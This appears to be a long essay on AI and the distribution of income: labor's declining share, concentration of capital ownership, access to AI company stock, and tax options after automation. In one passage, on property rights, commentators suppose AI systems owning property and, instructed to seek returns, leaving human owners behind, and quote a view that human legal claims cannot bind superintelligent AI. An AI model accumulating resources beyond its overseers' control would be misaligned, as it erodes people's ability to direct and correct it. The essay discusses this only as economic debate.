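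The assumption can distort the trend. Money and Banking's *Labor's Declining Share* cites Elsby, Hobijn and Sahin, who attributed a third of the apparent decline in the BLS measure to its treatment of the self-employed. After correcting for this, they still found that labor's share fell by a little more than four percentage points between 1948–87 and 2010–12. Giandrea and Sprague have published evidence against this correction. *Three Measures of Labor's Share* (Mullin 2019) explains that some economists avoid the problem by looking only at corporations, which have no self-employed owners.

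Both official measures use gross income, which includes depreciation, the value that equipment and buildings lose as they wear out or go out of date. A firm that earns $100 and needs $15 to replace old machines has only $85 to divide between workers and owners. Karabarbounis (2023), in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, puts American income in 2019 at about $22 trillion before depreciation and $18 trillion after. Depreciation grew from 12.8% of gross domestic income in 1970 to 16.5% in 2024, according to *labor share research*, a page on the code-sharing site GitHub. Over those years employees' pay fell from 58.4% to 51.9% of gross income, but only from about 67% to 62% of income after depreciation.

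The Tax Foundation, a think tank, also subtracts taxes on production, such as tariffs, which raise the nonlabor share without giving owners anything. It finds that labor's share of what remains is within its historical range. The share could still have fallen within that range, and the result depends on how one divides the income of people like the plumber. But income after depreciation is the better measure of what people can spend, and subtracting depreciation will matter more as companies buy AI chips, which lose their value within a few years. A boom in data centers could lower labor's share of gross income even if the owners had no more left to spend.

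### The American record

| | BLS measure | Commerce Department measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 66.2% (fourth quarter) | 55.4% |
| 2000 | 63.9% (first quarter) | 56.6% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% | – |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% | – |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 52.7% | 49.6% |

The last two Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) figures come from the agency's own releases, the latest of which is *Productivity and Costs* (2026). *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reproduces the agency's figures for 1960 and early 2026, and *A new low for American workers* (Popular Information) gives the agency's 2000 figure. The Commerce Department's annual figures are in *Shares of gross domestic income* (2025) on FRED, a database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

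From 1960 to 2000, the BLS measure fell by 2.3 points while the Commerce Department's rose by 1.2. They probably diverged in part because fewer people worked for themselves, so more of the country's labor income was employees' pay. Since 2000, the BLS measure has fallen by 11.2 points and the Commerce Department's by 7.

International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reported that 2026 could be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half of national income. But employees received 49.5% in 1929 itself, so 2026 would be the second such year.

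Small quarterly changes mean little, because the agencies revise their figures. At the end of June, Scheid (2026), writing for the financial data company S&P Global, gave the latest BLS figure as 54.1%. By August, the BLS figure for the first quarter was 53.7%.

### Productivity, pay and profits

In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in nonfarm business rose by 2.4%. Real hourly compensation, which is pay and benefits adjusted for consumer prices, rose by 0.7%. When consumer prices and the prices of what businesses produce rise at about the same rate, as they did that year, a gap of that size lowers labor's share by about 1.7%, from roughly 53.6% to 52.7%. In the year to the second quarter, real hourly compensation had fallen by 0.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

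Profits grew much faster. Nonfinancial corporations made 18.7% more profit per unit of output in the third quarter than a year earlier. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that total corporate profits rose by $384 billion in the second quarter and $206 billion in the third, at annual rates.

The same gap appears over longer periods. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, or about 17% in total. Jared Bernstein's *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* quotes the journalist Greg Ip's finding that over roughly the same period hourly wages rose by 3% after inflation and profits by 50%. Wages leave out benefits, so the comparison with productivity is rough. Baker (2026) calculates in *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High* that corporate profits after tax rose from 5.8% of GDP in 2000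 to 12.2% in the third quarter of 2026. Lower corporate taxes account for some of that rise, so not all of it came out of workers' share.

### Other rich countries

The American decline isn't typical. Autor and Kausik find that labor's share rose by an average of 0.06% a year between 1995 and 2021 in Japan, the United Kingdom and nine European Union countries.

Other researchers describe a decline in labor's share across the industrialized world, and much of the disagreement is about measurement. Gilbert Cette, Lorraine Koehl and Thomas Philippon corrected for three sources of bias: the years a study starts and ends, self-employment, and income from housing. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The labor share is not in general falling* (2019), they then found no general decline in advanced economies, though the fall in the United States after 2000 remained a puzzle.

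Computers, industrial robots and cheap imports reached all these countries, so it is hard to blame the American decline on technology or trade alone. Differences in market power, labor law or the way firms used the technology may also have mattered. Neither comparison covers the years since ChatGPT appeared, so they don't show whether generative AI has affected Europe and Japan in the same way as the United States.

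### Rival explanations

Autor and Kausik list five common explanations for the long decline: technological change, globalization, changes in market structure, weaker unions and demographic change. Earlier automation could have lowered the share by giving machines tasks that people used to do. Globalization could have lowered it too. For example, a clothing company might move its sewing abroad and keep design and marketing at home, so American wages become a smaller part of the value it adds.

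Market power can lower labor's share without any change in how firms produce. If a firm sells its output for $100 and pays $60 in wages, labor receives 60%. If it raises its prices by 10% and loses no sales, labor receives $60 out of $110, or about 55%. The share can also fall when sales move to firms that pay a smaller share of their income in wages. If half of an industry's output comes from firms that pay 70% to labor and half from "superstar" firms that pay 40%, labor receives 55% overall. If the superstars grow to 80% of output, labor receives 46%, even though each firm still pays the same percentage to labor.

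Weaker unions give workers less power to claim part of their employer's profits. Bernstein adds that, at least before 2000, labor's share tended to recover when unemployment fell and workers could bargain harder. In the latest expansion, labor's share fell despite low unemployment.

*The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), by four researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, tests whether the economy had moved toward industries that employ few people. It divides the economy into fourteen sectors and separates changes within each from shifts between them. Between 2019 and 2024, as in the two previous downturns, changes within sectors accounted for the entire fall in the share of income going to wages and salaries. This is evidence that the cause wasn't a shift between sectors, such as from health care to manufacturing. It doesn't rule out the superstar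 explanation, because sales that move from one retailer to another stay within the same sector.

The researchers also found that labor's share after the pandemic followed much the same path as after recessions before 2000, rising sharply and then declining. They see little evidence that anything new is happening. But their breakdown by sector ends in 2024, before the record lows of 2026.

### How much is due to AI

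On the Commerce Department's measure, labor's share fell from 56.6% in 2000 to 51.7% in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and then to 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026. Only 2.1 points of that 7-point decline came after 2022. The share would have lost about 0.9 points in that time if it had kept falling at its average pace from 2000 to 2022. AI and other new factors would then account for the remaining 1.2 points or so. AI's effect could have been larger if the share would otherwise have recovered.

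Most of the fall since 2022 is recent. The share was still 51.4% in 2024, according to FRED's 2026 update, and 50.9% in 2025. AI spread quickly in those years, but tariffs also rose, and in 2026 so did oil prices. Baker's figures on profits by industry suggest several causes. Between 2019 and the second quarter of 2026, the whole economy grew by 53.5% in dollar terms. Over the same period, profits rose by 303% in computers and electronics and 270% in the information industry, but also by 292% in chemicals, which is largely drugs, and 590% in fossil fuels.

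Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, thinks even the recent productivity gains largely predate the AI boom. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, attributes these gains to a decade of ordinary automation, restrained hiring and capital spending. Roytburg also points out that much of the investment in AI is spent on imported servers. An imported server's price is counted as investment and then subtracted as an import, so the purchase itself adds nothing to American output. Scheid, by contrast, attributes the fall in labor's share at least partly to the adoption of AI.

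*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models how the gains from AI reach different households, but concludes that records linking people's use of AI to changes in their pay are not yet good enough to estimate the effect. Its figures for the current economy are therefore assumptions, used to test how sensitive the model is. The paper concludes with moderate confidence that AI now helps people with many tasks, but that the rents from AI remain concentrated and any broad gain in workers' income is incomplete.

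### What the record tests

In the United States, pay has grown more slowly than output for a quarter of a century, even though machines could do only part of the work. This contradicts the claim that wages rise with productivity, if that means they rise equally fast. But real pay has still grown slowly, so the data don't show that automation makes the average worker poorer.

Labor's share is also an incomplete measure of how widely economic gains are shared. It excludes consumer surplus, and it counts a chief executive's salary as labor income along with a cashier's. If AI companies paid a few thousand engineers enormous sums, labor's share could hold steady while most workers fell behind.

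These data also cannot show what AGI would do. The models in which labor's share falls toward zero assume that machines can do every task essential to growth, and no country's statistics cover such an economy.

Future data could still favor either side. If productivity grew by 4% a year for ten years, compared with a long-run American average of 2.2%, output per hour would be 48% higher. If consumer prices rose in line with other prices, the effect on pay would then depend on labor's share of income at the end of the decade.

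| Labor's share after ten years | Change in real hourly pay |
|---|---|
| 52.7% (no change) | +48% |
| 45% | +26% |
| 35.6% | none |
| 30% | −16% |

The first row would support the argument for wide sharing, especially if the typical worker's pay rose as fast as the average, and the last row would support the argument for concentration. A fall to 45% would support part of each argument, because workers would be much better off while owners took a growing share of income.

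A few years of data could mislead. Daco notes that in the 1990s a handful of companies took the early gains from computing, and wages rose later as cheaper software spread through the economy. Profits may also fall on their own. In *Record corporate profits*, Estrada (2026) reports a warning that their current level of 13.4% of GDP may be hard to sustain.

A further decline in labor's share wouldn't be enough to show that AI was the cause, because the share also failed to recover much in the expansions after 2001 and 2009. The evidence that AI was responsible would be stronger if the share, measured after depreciation, fell most in the industries that used AI most, and if it began to fall in countries where it had been steady.

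## Who owns the capital, and whether ownership would concentrate

Ownership of capital is already very unequal. The economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel argued in December 2025 that full automation would make it far more unequal. Their argument depends on how easily machines can replace people, who owns capital now, and how fast different fortunes grow.

### How accumulation changes capital's share

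If each input earns its marginal product, the ratio of capital income to labor income is

a/(1 − a) × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labor, both measured so that they equal 1 at the start, when capital's share of income is a. σ is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, assumed constant.

Suppose capital's share of income is 40% and capital per worker then grows tenfold. There are ten times as many machines per worker, but each machine earns less relative to a worker. At σ = 0.5, each machine's earnings relative to a worker's fall by a factor of 100, so capital income falls to a tenth of its old level relative to labor income. At σ = 2, they fall only by a factor of about three, so capital income grows relative to labor income and exceeds it.

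| Elasticity σ | Earnings of a machine relative to a worker | Capital income per $1 of labor income | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before the growth) | 1 | $0.67 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 1/100 | $0.07 | 6% |
| 1 | 1/10 | $0.67 | 40% |
| 2 | about 1/3 | $2.11 | 68% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 1 | $6.67 | 87% |

At σ = 2, output in this example grows about 3.5-fold and the average wage rises by 86%, even though labor's share of income falls from 60% to 32%.

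### Piketty's theory and the past

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless governments redistribute heavily or a shock such as a major war interrupts it. The rich save a larger share of their income than the poor. They also earn higher returns, partly because people with large fortunes can pay for better managers. As evidence, Piketty cited American university endowments, the largest of which earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010.

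These habits give the rich a growing share of the capital, but they make incomes steadily more unequal only if capital's share of income doesn't shrink as capital accumulates. That requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of at least one. Piketty thought the elasticity had been above one for centuries. Trammell and Patel side with the more common view that it was below one, because extra tools add little without extra workers to use them.

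A good deal of evidence suggests that capital has been a poor substitute for labor. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found this to be true, at least in the United States. Among countries with the latest technology, a smaller share of income tends to go to capital in those with more capital per worker. And if machines had been good substitutes for workers, accumulating them would have been enough to keep the economy growing, and each improvement in technology could have raised the growth rate permanently. Instead, growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady.

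Piketty's evidence came from Britain and France, which had less capital relative to output in the middle of the 20th century than before or since. At a low elasticity, capital's share should have risen in those years, but it dipped. Trammell and Patel suggest that heavy regulation of capital may explain this. They also cite Matthew Rognlie, who excluded housing, corrected for depreciation and prices, and found that the amount of capital and its share had moved in opposite directions, as a low elasticity would predict. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) draws on Rognlie to caution that much of the measured rise in capital's share comes from housing and markups rather than productive equipment.

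Computing shows the same pattern. In a June 2026 interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, Patel cited Chad Jones's finding that the share of the economy spent on computing has declined, even though the number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold. Patel thinks AI may be ending this decline. The H100, an older Nvidia chip, costs more to rent than it did three years ago, although the world has far more computing power. One chip's rental price over three years is weak evidence, but we would expect it to rise if AI were creating new uses for compute faster than factories could add it.

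### How far the share could rise

A hammer is useful only if a worker uses it, but a robot that can do a whole job needs no worker, so adding more robots doesn't require more people. Trammell and Patel therefore expect that under full automation, capital will stay useful however much of it there is, and its share of income will approach 100%.

Albrecht doubts that the share would get that far, pointing out that for it to do so, capital would have to grow faster than labor forever, unless machines are perfect substitutes for people. But savers will keep adding capital only while its return covers depreciation and pays them for waiting.

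With σ = 2 and a starting capital share of 40%, as before, the return on capital falls toward 40% of its starting level as capital accumulates, but never below it. If the return starts at 15% a year before depreciation, machines lose 5% of their value a year, and savers require 4% a year after depreciation, capital per worker stops growing once the return before depreciation falls to 9%.

| Starting return | Depreciation | Growth in capital per worker | Final capital share |
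|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5% | 9-fold | 67% |
| 30% | 5% | Unlimited | Approaches 100% |
| 30% | 10% | 81-fold | 86% |

If better technology doubles the starting return to 30%, the return never falls below 12% and accumulation never stops. But if the same progress also makes machines obsolete sooner, raising depreciation to 10%, accumulation stops again and labor keeps 14% of income. Albrecht considers depreciation of 30% a year plausible for the most advanced AI hardware. Accumulation would then continue indefinitely only if capital earned 33% a year, including 3% for waiting, no matter how much capital already existed.

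Albrecht's warning about obsolescence is weaker than it looks, because chips lose value mainly when newer ones do the same work for less. An owner whose chip loses 30% of its value this way can replace its computing power for 30% less. If prices keep falling, a given amount of compute has to earn less to be worth buying, so accumulation need not stop. Albrecht himself lists cheaper investment among the things that would help capital grow without limit.

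Trammell has also become more cautious about where capital's share would end up. He told Patel in June that even full automation has an ambiguous effect on it, because people might tire of machine-made goods so quickly that the value of those goods fell faster than their quantity rose. His central prediction is still that labor's share will fall, because new machine-made products will keep appearing, as in his Coca-Cola analogy.

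### What people own now

Trammell and Patel put the US Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If everyone's wealth consisted of shares in one fund that owned all the capital, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75 as capital's share of income approached 100%. If capital's share stopped at 86%, and the Gini rose linearly with it from today's share of about 40%, the Gini would reach about 0.67.

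But people own different kinds of capital. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans, usually as a home or part of one. Trammell and Patel think an ordinary house is about the worst asset to hold during a leap in automation, since nobody needs it to make chips, robots or energy. They think most of its value comes from the building, which wears out, and from being near other people, which they expect to matter less. Land itself is often cheap. The price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

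A paid-off house protects a family's standard of living even if its price never rises, because the family doesn't pay rent, and rent is one of the expenses least likely to fall when AI makes other things cheap. But the house doesn't give the family a claim on the income from AI, and it could lose much of its value if nearby jobs disappear.

Company shares do give such a claim, and far fewer people own them in any quantity. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no stock. Trammell and Patel report how American households' public stock was divided in 2023:

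| Households by wealth | Share of public stock | Holding per household, relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | 54 times |
| Next 9% | 39% | 4.3 times |
| Next 40% | 6% | 0.15 times |
| Poorest 50% | 1% | 0.02 times |

The average household in the top 1% owns about 2,700 times as much stock as the average household in the bottom half. The Gini coefficient for stock ownership would be 0.9 even if everyone within each group owned the same amount, and the true figure is probably higher because holdings within the top 1% are so unequal.

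### Whether small investors can buy into AI

Private companies are harder still to invest in, and Trammell and Patel calculate that such companies' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% by late 2025. The usual explanation is that more of a company's value now lies in technology that outsiders struggle to assess and the company doesn't want to describe publicly. Unlike small investors, large ones can do their own research under a confidentiality agreement. A company may therefore stay private while it is growing fastest, with the gains going to its founders, early employees and backers. When their essay appeared, the sultan of Oman could invest directly in xAI, but an American saving through a workplace retirement plan could not.

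Some of these companies have since gone public. In Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), completed in November 2026, investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in all (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (Revell, 2026) reports that index funds should give ordinary retirement savers a stake over time. SpaceX reserved more than 20% of the shares in its own record-breaking IPO for individuals, according to *From SpaceX to Jersey Mike’s, companies are finally taking retail investors seriously* (Roberts, 2026). OpenAI remains private and has delayed its IPO until the first half of 2027, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026).

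Trammell now worries less about this part of the argument. In June he said that, excluding the smallest firms, private companies made up well under 20% of the market value of American firms, and that buying a slice of the whole economy was already not that hard. He guessed that AI would make it easier by reducing the cost of the disclosures public companies must make.

The order in which people get to buy still matters. Private investors had already valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, so its founders, staff and backers had profited from its growth to that size before the public could buy shares. Trading opened at $111.50, giving those who had received shares at $83 a paper gain of 34%, or about $32 billion in total. Jay Ritter, an economist who studies IPOs, told Roberts that banks deliberately underprice new shares and prefer to offer them to favored clients. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic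 weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail*, reported in October that Anthropic had considered setting aside up to 20% for individuals.

Small investors thus tend to buy in late rather than not at all. If most of the growth in AI companies' value is still to come, they will miss little of it. Access to the market does not help people who have no savings to invest.

### How equal fortunes could drift apart

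Trammell and Patel first imagine a fully automated economy in which everyone pays the same tax rate, saves the same fraction of income, earns the same return and avoids disasters. Income inequality would then settle at some high level, such as a Gini coefficient of 0.95. The highest national figure they find on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

They expect it to keep rising instead, because people save different shares of their income. Suppose a woman and a man each have $1 million and earn 20% a year. She saves 90% of her income, so her fortune grows by 18% a year, while he saves 50% and his grows by 10%. After 20 years she has $27.4 million and he has $6.7 million, a ratio of about four to one. After a century it would be about 1,100 to one. At a return of 5%, the same saving rates would produce a ratio of only 1.5 to one after 20 years.

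Their spending diverges more slowly than their wealth. In the first year she spends $20,000 and he spends $100,000, and she doesn't overtake him for about 23 years. This delay matters to people who care about inequality in consumption rather than wealth, a view thezvi attributes to the economist Tom Holden.

Differences in attitudes to risk would also make people's wealth diverge. Suppose an investment each year either triples the money put into it or loses it all, with equal odds. Someone who always puts a quarter of her wealth into it will typically grow richer by about 6% a year. If she put in a tenth, her wealth would typically grow by about 4% a year. If she put in half, it would typically not grow, and if she put in all of it, she would soon be ruined. The Kelly rule, a formula for the fastest long-run growth, gives a quarter as the share to invest here. Trammell and Patel note that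 if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, people who roughly follow this rule will almost certainly end up owning nearly everything, given enough time.

Large fortunes have usually broken up as heirs squandered them, and founders who began with little have built new ones. Young people could also save from their wages. If AI does the work of both founders and employees, someone born without capital has no way to start accumulating it, and a family that spends its fortune can't earn it back. Trusts already let people leave money to descendants without allowing them to spend it quickly, and Trammell and Patel expect such arrangements to become more common.

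Imas, who heads research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, is less sure that people will accumulate wealth indefinitely. He says most people also want admiration and comfort, and that the great industrialists ended up building libraries. Patel replies that they did so because they were going to die. He adds that a few people who kept accumulating would be enough to change the economy, because their fortunes would grow fastest.

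The arithmetic supports Patel, but wealth would concentrate slowly. At the growth rates in the example above, a group of heavy savers who began with a thousandth of all wealth would need about 98 years to own half of it. That assumes nothing interrupts their gains, such as a new tax, a war or heirs who spend the money.

### Whether owners would spend their money on people

Ben Thompson of Stratechery doubts that human work would lose its value even if machines could do all of it. In 1810, 81% of Americans worked in agriculture, and two centuries later about 1% did. Food became cheap, and people found work that nobody in 1810 could have imagined, such as podcasting. Thompson also expects people to keep wanting human work, and thinks an abundance of AI art will make human art more valuable.

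Thompson also accuses Trammell and Patel of a one-sided view of human nature. He argues that if people in a world of plenty still mind that others have more, they will also still want things from each other, and that desire creates jobs.

In Imas's more modest version of the case, a machine might do most of a doctor's work while patients still paid extra for a person to explain the diagnosis and comfort them. He says economists lack the data to tell how much extra people would pay, or in how many jobs.

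Even if owners strongly prefer human work, that might not keep labor's share of income up, because the preference affects only what they consume. Patel notes that Mark Zuckerberg pays for martial arts instructors and dancers but keeps most of his wealth in Meta, which uses its money to build data centers. Under full automation, such investment would need no workers. Trammell adds that people who prefer investing to consuming will save more, so the economy's spending will shift toward investment over time.

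Suppose the two savers each spend half of what they consume on other people's services. At first, workers receive 15% of the savers' combined income. After 20 years they receive only about 9%, because most of the income now belongs to the wowho saves 90%, but the total paid to them has grown from $60,000 a year to about $610,000. Thompson could therefore be right that people will still have well-paid work, even if Trammell and Patel are right that labor's share will shrink.

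### Whether property rights would survive

Thompson and thezvi doubt that today's property law would survive AI this powerful. Thompson expects ideas about ownership to shift considerably if the world moves toward such abundance.

One of thezvi's reasons is that AI systems might come to own property, since trading and making contracts would be awkward if they couldn't. But if they could, the highest returns would go to AI systems instructed to seek them, and human owners would fall behind as modest savers fall behind heavy ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom thezvi quotes, likens human legal claims over superintelligent AI to a crayon note to the sea saying that you own it.

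This is an objection to the premise that people will go on owning AI, not to the claim that ownership among people would become more unequal. If people stay in charge, property law could still change in either direction. A democratic majority might take more from the largest owners, as Trammell and Patel propose through a progressive tax on capital. A government that answered to a few rich people might do the reverse. If courts became unreliable, small shareholders would probably suffer first, because they own a claim on a company but don't control it.

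### Growing rich on a small share

People can fall behind the richest without becoming poor, which is why thezvi wouldn't mind others owning galaxies. Trammell expects that when machines are productive enough to replace most workers, small savings will soon buy a great deal.

With a 20% return, $10,000 in an index fund would grow to $1.17 million in 50 years even if its owner spent half of the investment income every year. By then she could spend about $117,000 a year. Her share of the world's wealth might still have shrunk to almost nothing if others had saved 90% of their investment income.

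That owner can wait because she has something else to live on. Suppose instead that three people have no wages, earn 20% on their savings, and each spend $20,000 at the end of every year.

| Savings at the start | Savings after 20 years |
|---|---|
| $90,000 | None (gone in the 13th year) |
| $100,000 | $100,000 |
| $110,000 | $483,000 |

Small differences at the start determine who grows rich and who runs out of money. Cheaper goods would lower the savings people need. If the same living standard cost $10,000 a year, $50,000 of savings would sustain it. But a quarter of Americans have no wealth to grow, and thezvi agrees that they would depend on government transfers or private charity. He adds that a very small tax could support everyone in a world this rich.

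### Countries as owners

The same reasoning applies between countries. For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones. They had plenty of labor and little equipment, so importing machines and know-how made their workers much more productive. For example, if two countries had the same technology and a capital share of one third, a machine would earn about 4.6 times as much in the country with a tenth as much capital per worker.

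Trammell and Patel credit Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz with the point that this advantage disappears once capital can easily stand in for labor. A robot factory that needs no workers earns no more in a country full of underemployed people than in an empty one. If two countries then save the same fraction of income and earn the same return, both will grow, but one that starts with a tenth of the other's capital per person will stay at a tenth.

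The supply chain for AI is concentrated in a few countries. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia are American. Patel lists South Korea, which makes the specialized memory for AI chips; Taiwan, which has the chip factories; and the Netherlands, home of ASML, which makes the machines that print the circuits. He names India and Nigeria as examples of countries outside the chain.

A country can host machines without owning them. American firms are building data centers in the United Arab Emirates and other Gulf states, attracted by the region's oil. The host country can charge for energy and land and collect taxes, but the profits belong to the shareholders, wherever they live. Income from natural resources offers limited help for now. Trammell and Patel put it at around 5% of world income, and note that foreigners own about half of the natural resources of some poorer countries, such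 as South Africa.

A country without an AI industry can still buy shares in other countries' companies. Trammell suggests that poor countries start soon, either through a state investment fund or by subsidizing their citizens' purchases. For example, a country with an average income of $2,000 could put $100 per person into foreign shares every year.

| Yearly return | Years of saving | Fund per person | Yearly income from it |
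|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | $3,300 | $165 |
| 20% | 10 | $2,600 | $520 |
| 20% | 20 | $18,700 | $3,700 |

With a 20% return, after 20 years the fund earns more per person each year than the country's income per person at the start. If the government waits ten years to begin, the fund is only a seventh as large by the same date. But saving 5% of income is hard for people this poor, and their wages may fall before the fund has grown.

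Countries also have to buy shares in the right companies. Imas contrasts electricity, whose benefits went mostly to the businesses and households that used it, with social media, whose profits went mostly to the platforms. If AI turns out like electricity, firms everywhere will profit from it and a broad index fund will be enough. Open-weight models that trail the best ones by only a few months make this more likely, and they would let Nigerian firms use AI without owning any of the companies that develop it. If a few developers keep the profits, a country would need shares in those developers, perhaps before they went public. Trammell would put investing ahead of retraining workers because AI could arrive quickly, but he would still support training. If AGI takes decades, a country that has taught its people to use the latest tools can still catch up as countries have in the past.

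## Whether taxes and public ownership could share the gains

If most of the income from AI goes to a small group of owners, governments could still share it by taxing those owners or by owning part of the capital themselves. Andreessen claims instead that markets would spread the gains without help. Anyone who answers doubts about that claim by pointing to redistribution has conceded the doubts, and has to argue instead that governments could raise enough money without badly damaging the economy, and that they would choose to do so even for people whose work nobody needed.

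### How large a tax would have to be

Suppose a government wants to tax capital income and pay everyone $20,000 a year. The table uses the earlier cases in which output starts at $100,000 per person and grows threefold or tenfold while labor's share falls from 60% to 10%.

| | Output per person | Capital income per person | Tax rate to pay everyone $20,000 | Tax rate to pay everyone 20% of output |
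|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $100,000 | $40,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Smaller growth | $300,000 | $270,000 | 7.4% | 22% |
| Large growth | $1,000,000 | $900,000 | 2.2% | 22% |

As the economy grows, a fixed payment takes a shrinking share of capital income, while a payment that keeps pace with output still takes 22%. It is therefore much easier to prevent poverty than to preserve people's relative position. Similarly, in Jackson and Kanik's model, the tax needed to guarantee the old wage eventually falls, while the tax needed to equalize incomes keeps rising.

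Actual tax rates would have to be higher than those in the table. If owners need a third of their capital income to replace worn-out machines, each rate rises by half. The government would also lose most of what it now collects from wages. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) puts total American taxes at about 25% of GDP. With labor's share at 10%, raising that much from capital income alone would take another 28% of that income, before subtracting the cost of replacing worn-out machines.

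### What governments could tax or own

| Instrument | What it reaches | What it discourages | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage tax | Pay for work | Working | Labor's share is small |
| Consumption tax | Spending, whatever pays for it | Little, if people expect a constant rate | Owners reinvest nearly everything |
| Capital income tax | Returns on machines, chips and buildings | Saving and investment | Capital moves abroad |
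| Inheritance tax | Wealth left to heirs | Saving for heirs | Owners live very long or use trusts |
| Land tax | Income from sites and natural resources | Almost nothing | Land earns a small share of income |
| Tax on exceptional AI profits | Rents from market power | Nothing, if the government measures rents correctly | The government mistakes a reward for risk for a rent |
| Public shareholding | Dividends and rising share prices | Depends on how the state gets the shares | Share prices fall |

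Today's governments rely heavily on taxing work. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that a wage tax can raise, as a fraction of output:

R = s/(1 + εs)

Here, s is labor's share of income and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when they keep less of their pay. If ε is 0.5 and labor's share is 60%, a wage tax can raise up to 46% of output. At a labor share of 10%, it can raise less than 10% of output. Once labor's share falls below about 29%, no wage tax can raise the 25% of output that the United States now collects in taxes.

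Korinek and Lockwood would then rely mainly on taxing consumption. A tax that adds 50% to every price takes a third of what people spend, whether they spend it today or in 20 years. A tax on capital income takes nothing from someone who spends $100 today but a large share from someone who saves it. At a return of 20%, $100 grows to about $3,800 in 20 years, but to only about $670 if the government takes half of each year's return. The capital tax therefore discourages saving, while a constant consumption tax works like a one-time levy on existing wealth plus a tax on future wages.

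That tax may take a long time to collect. An owner with an income of $1 million who buys goods priced at $100,000 before tax pays $50,000 under the 50% consumption tax, or 5% of income. A worker who spends an entire income of $60,000 pays $20,000, or 33%. If the owner's savings grow 20% a year and the owner spends them after 20 years, the government will collect nearly $11 million on them, but people without an income can't wait that long. Trammell and Patel add that a government can't easily promise never to change the rate, so the rich may delay spending until the tax is low.

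### Taxing capital when capital drives growth

Trammell and Patel recommend a high and progressive tax on capital anyway, because they see almost no other way to limit inequality after full automation. They think one traditional objection to heavy taxes, that they discourage hard work and new businesses, will disappear once machines do the work and start the businesses. They also expect voters to regard a fortune from capital, especially an inherited one, as less deserved than high pay. Until full automation, however, some essential tasks will still need people, and taxing those people heavily could greatly reduce output.

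But Trammell and Patel also expect taxes on capital, which discourage saving, to do more harm than they do now. In today's economy, lower saving reduces output but doesn't permanently reduce growth, which comes mainly from better technology. If machines can build more machines without human help, lower saving slows growth for as long as the tax lasts.

Suppose capital produces everything, earns 20% a year, and belongs to owners who reinvest 90% of their income after tax. The government pays out all the revenue and people spend it. The economy then grows by 9% a year with a 50% tax on capital income, and by about 16% with a 10% tax. The lower tax raises a fifth as much money in the first year, but after about 25 years it raises more each year than the higher one.

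Korinek and Lockwood compare this choice to harvesting a growing tree. In their model, if AI systems own all the capital, or a few human owners have so much that they reinvest nearly everything, a consumption tax reaches very little, so the government has to tax capital itself. In the simplest version, the best tax takes about 4% of the capital each year, a common estimate of the rate at which people discount the future. With a 20% return, that is nearly a quarter of capital income. If people care more about smoothing their consumption over time, the rate rises to about 11%, or nearly two thirds of capital income. The case for taxing capital therefore allows a wide range of rates, and a society that wants help soon will choose a higher one.

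Inheritance taxes may do less harm. According to Trammell and Patel, people care less about what their heirs will receive than about their own future spending, and around half of what they leave is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. Taxing these accidental bequests hardly affects saving. Trammell and Patel propose taxing large inheritances and subsidizing small ones, perhaps with a payment to every newborn. The plan would reach today's adults slowly, and more slowly still if people lived much longer.

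### Land and exceptional profits

A land tax doesn't reduce the amount of land or drive it abroad. Korinek and Lockwood extend this argument to other things in fixed supply, such as radio spectrum, satellite orbits and rare earth deposits. Trammell and Patel consider such taxes insufficient because natural resources earn no more than about 5% of income, so even a 100% tax on those earnings would raise no more than that.

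They are right if the goal is to limit inequality, but 5% could be plenty to prevent poverty. In the large-growth case above, income from natural resources comes to $50,000 per person, so a 40% tax on it would pay everyone $20,000. Before AI, even a 100% tax on it would have paid everyone only $5,000.

Governments could also tax rents from market power, such as the part of a chip designer's profit that exceeds what it needed to make the investment worthwhile. Korinek and Lockwood explain that in principle the rate could approach 100% without discouraging investment. But rents are hard to tell from rewards for risk. Suppose an investor puts $1 billion into each of ten AI companies. Nine fail, and after ten years the tenth is worth $15 billion. The successful company looks very profitable, but the investor has earned only about 4% a year on the $10 billion. If the government took 90% of that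 company's $14 billion gain, the investor would be left with $2.4 billion and wouldn't try again.

A cash-flow tax avoids this by treating gains and losses alike. At a rate of 50%, the government in effect becomes a half-owner, paying half of every investment, including the failures, and taking half of whatever comes back. If $10 billion of investment returns $15 billion, the investor puts in $5 billion and receives $7.5 billion, the same rate of return as without the tax.

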